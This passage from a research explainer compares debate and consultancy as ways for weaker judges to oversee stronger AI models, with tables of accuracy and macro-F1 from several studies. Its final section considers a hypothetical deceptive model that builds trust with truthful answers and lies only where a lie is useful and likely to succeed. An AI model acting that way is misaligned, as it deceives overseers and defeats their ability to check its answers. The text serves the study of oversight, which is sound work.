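The researchers then used climate claims and had the consultant argue for the side it preferred, which was correct 92.5 percent of the time. Debate's lead fell to 3.8 points. But the topic had also changed, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of free choice alone.

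The Covid results allow a rough estimate of that effect. Rahman and colleagues break accuracy down by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. Combining those figures gives one accuracy for right consultants and another for wrong ones, and reweighting these two gives the expected accuracy if consultants were right 92.5 percent of the time.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy, random sides | Consultant right | Consultant wrong | Consultancy, reweighted |
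|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 60% | 84% | 37% | 80% |
| Mainstream | 71% | 56% | 86% | 29% | 82% |
| Skeptical | 69% | 64% | 82% | 47% | 79% |

By this estimate, consultancy on the Covid claims would have gone from 10 points behind debate to 10 points ahead. The two methods would have tied if the consultants had been right about 70 percent of the time. Since debate kept a small lead on the climate claims, something else about that experiment must have helped debate or hurt consultancy.

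The reweighting also nearly eliminates the difference between the two groups of judges. Both did about equally well when the consultant was right, but mainstream judges were fooled much more often when it was wrong, so debate helped them more when sides were assigned at random. If consultants had seldom been wrong, debate would have trailed consultancy by about 11 points among mainstream judges and 10 among skeptics.

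The estimate assumes that judges would respond to each argument as they did before. A consultant might choose falsehoods that are more convincing than assigned ones, but this would have little effect because only 7.5 percent of its answers are false. Even if all the false answers convinced the judges, they would be right 78 percent of the time.

A bigger problem is that judges might change their behavior if they knew how reliable the consultant was. If the consultant is right 92.5 percent of the time, the odds that it is right are about 12 to 1 before the judge reads its argument. If the argument alone would leave an undecided judge 40 percent confident in the consultant's answer, or at odds of 2 to 3, a judge who also considered the track record should be 89 percent confident. Such a judge would accept nearly all of the consultant's answers, including most of the wrong ones.

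Recchia and colleagues studied people in roughly this position. They told 192 participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and chose difficult questions on which it was right 75 percent of the time. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both answers before talking to it. Reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but did not make them more accurate overall. In a second study, people who checked GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

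### A critic that may agree

In a May 2026 study, Elasky and colleagues let both participants choose their sides. One model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem and assesses whether the solution is correct.

In this design, the proposer defends the answer it judges correct, so any wrong answer it defends is its own mistake rather than an assigned one. The critic can agree with a solution it judges correct without spoiling the measurement.

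The comparison method was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The experiments also included answer-only judging, where the judge sees the solution but no arguments, and a version that added only the critic's first statement.

The scores are macro-F1, which is high only if a judge labels both correct and incorrect solutions accurately. For the "correct" verdict, F1 combines the share of the judge's "correct" labels that were deserved with the share of correct solutions that received that label. F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 74 percent of solutions are correct, a judge who labels them all "correct" has an accuracy of 74 percent but a macro-F1 of 0.43.

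The table shows debate's lead over consultancy in macro-F1, multiplied by 100. The last two columns show how much the judge's approval rate for solutions changed after it read the critic's first statement, compared with seeing the solution alone.

| Debaters and judge | Debate's lead | Approval of right solutions | Approval of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | +2 points | −35 points |
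| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | +12 points | −21 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | +33 points | +9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | +1 point | +5 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3 points | −1 point |

Debate helped in the first three pairings. The larger Qwen judge and the Gemini judge had been approving too many wrong solutions, and the critic mostly helped by getting them to reject these. Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many correct solutions to puzzles it could rarely solve itself, and the critic mostly helped by persuading it to approve them. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the samples were large enough to rule out a gain from debate of more than about three to five points.

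The judges in those last two pairings also checked the solutions less often once a critic had spoken. A review of the gpt-oss judge's correct verdicts found that it had worked through the problem itself in 82 percent of consultancy cases and 31 percent of debate cases.

The results for answer-only judging show how much difference the proposer's own defense made. The second row reports the same test as the first, but with the simpler, less suspicious prompt.

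| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Same, simpler prompt | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The defense made little difference in any of these cases, whereas the assigned consultants in the study by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues misled the judge. The tasks and models differed, but the contrast supports the objection that assigning positions makes consultancy look artificially weak. Giving the Qwen judge a second consultant, with its own solution and defense, didn't close the gap with debate either.

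A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post about the study, raised two objections. The first is that macro-F1 favors judges who approve and reject equally often. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves half of them at random scores 0.50, and one who approves 90 percent at random scores 0.40. A critic could therefore raise the score by ten points just by making the judge approve less often.

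In the three pairings where debate helped, wrongful approvals were 7 to 10 points lower in debate than in consultancy, while wrongful rejections stayed about the same. If the judges had only become less agreeable, they would also have rejected more correct solutions.

The commenter's second objection is that a critic free to agree is a "scaffolded grader" and not a debater. The results fit this description, because where debate helped, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own. The judge was mostly adopting a better-informed second opinion. The design shows whether that opinion is useful, but it can't separate the critic's persuasive skill from the advantage of being right, because the critic never argues for a position it rejects.

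Letting the model choose its side also leaves some mistakes unopposed. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, and in those cases the judge hears two speakers defend the same wrong solution. An opponent with an assigned side would have attacked those solutions, but it would have attacked correct ones too.

### Why experimenters still assign sides

The simplest reason to assign sides at random is to get enough cases in which the model argues for the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that random assignment gives an experiment equal power to study right and wrong advocates. In 100 consultancies, the consultant would argue for the wrong answer in about 50, enough to estimate the wrong-side win rate to within about 14 percentage points. If consultants chose their own sides and were right 92.5 percent of the time, only seven or eight would be wrong, and the margin of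 error would be about 36 points. Collecting 50 wrong cases would then take about 670 consultancies, and more as models improve.

Researchers can get more cases in which the model argues for a wrong answer by using harder questions, as Elasky and colleagues did with their logic puzzles. But then the right and wrong cases come from different kinds of questions, so comparing them mixes the effect of truth with the effect of difficulty. Random assignment lets researchers test both sides of the same question.

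The other reason is that models might one day choose to mislead. Experiments in which the model chooses its side have mostly recorded honest mistakes on questions that were hard for the model. A model that meant to deceive could also lie about easy questions, where it could tell which evidence to leave out. Kenton and colleagues discarded those cases when they filtered their consultancies. On closed questions, Gemini got the right answer 84 percent of the time, so they dropped 84 percent of the consultancies in which it defended a wrong answer.

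Assigned falsehoods are an imperfect substitute, partly because models trained to be honest may argue for them badly. The choice of questions is also unrealistic, because a deceptive model would have no reason to lie at random. It could earn trust by telling the truth until a lie was both useful and likely to succeed. On the ten questions above, an advocate that lied twice would pick the two misleading ones and succeed 80 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent if it placed the two lies at random.
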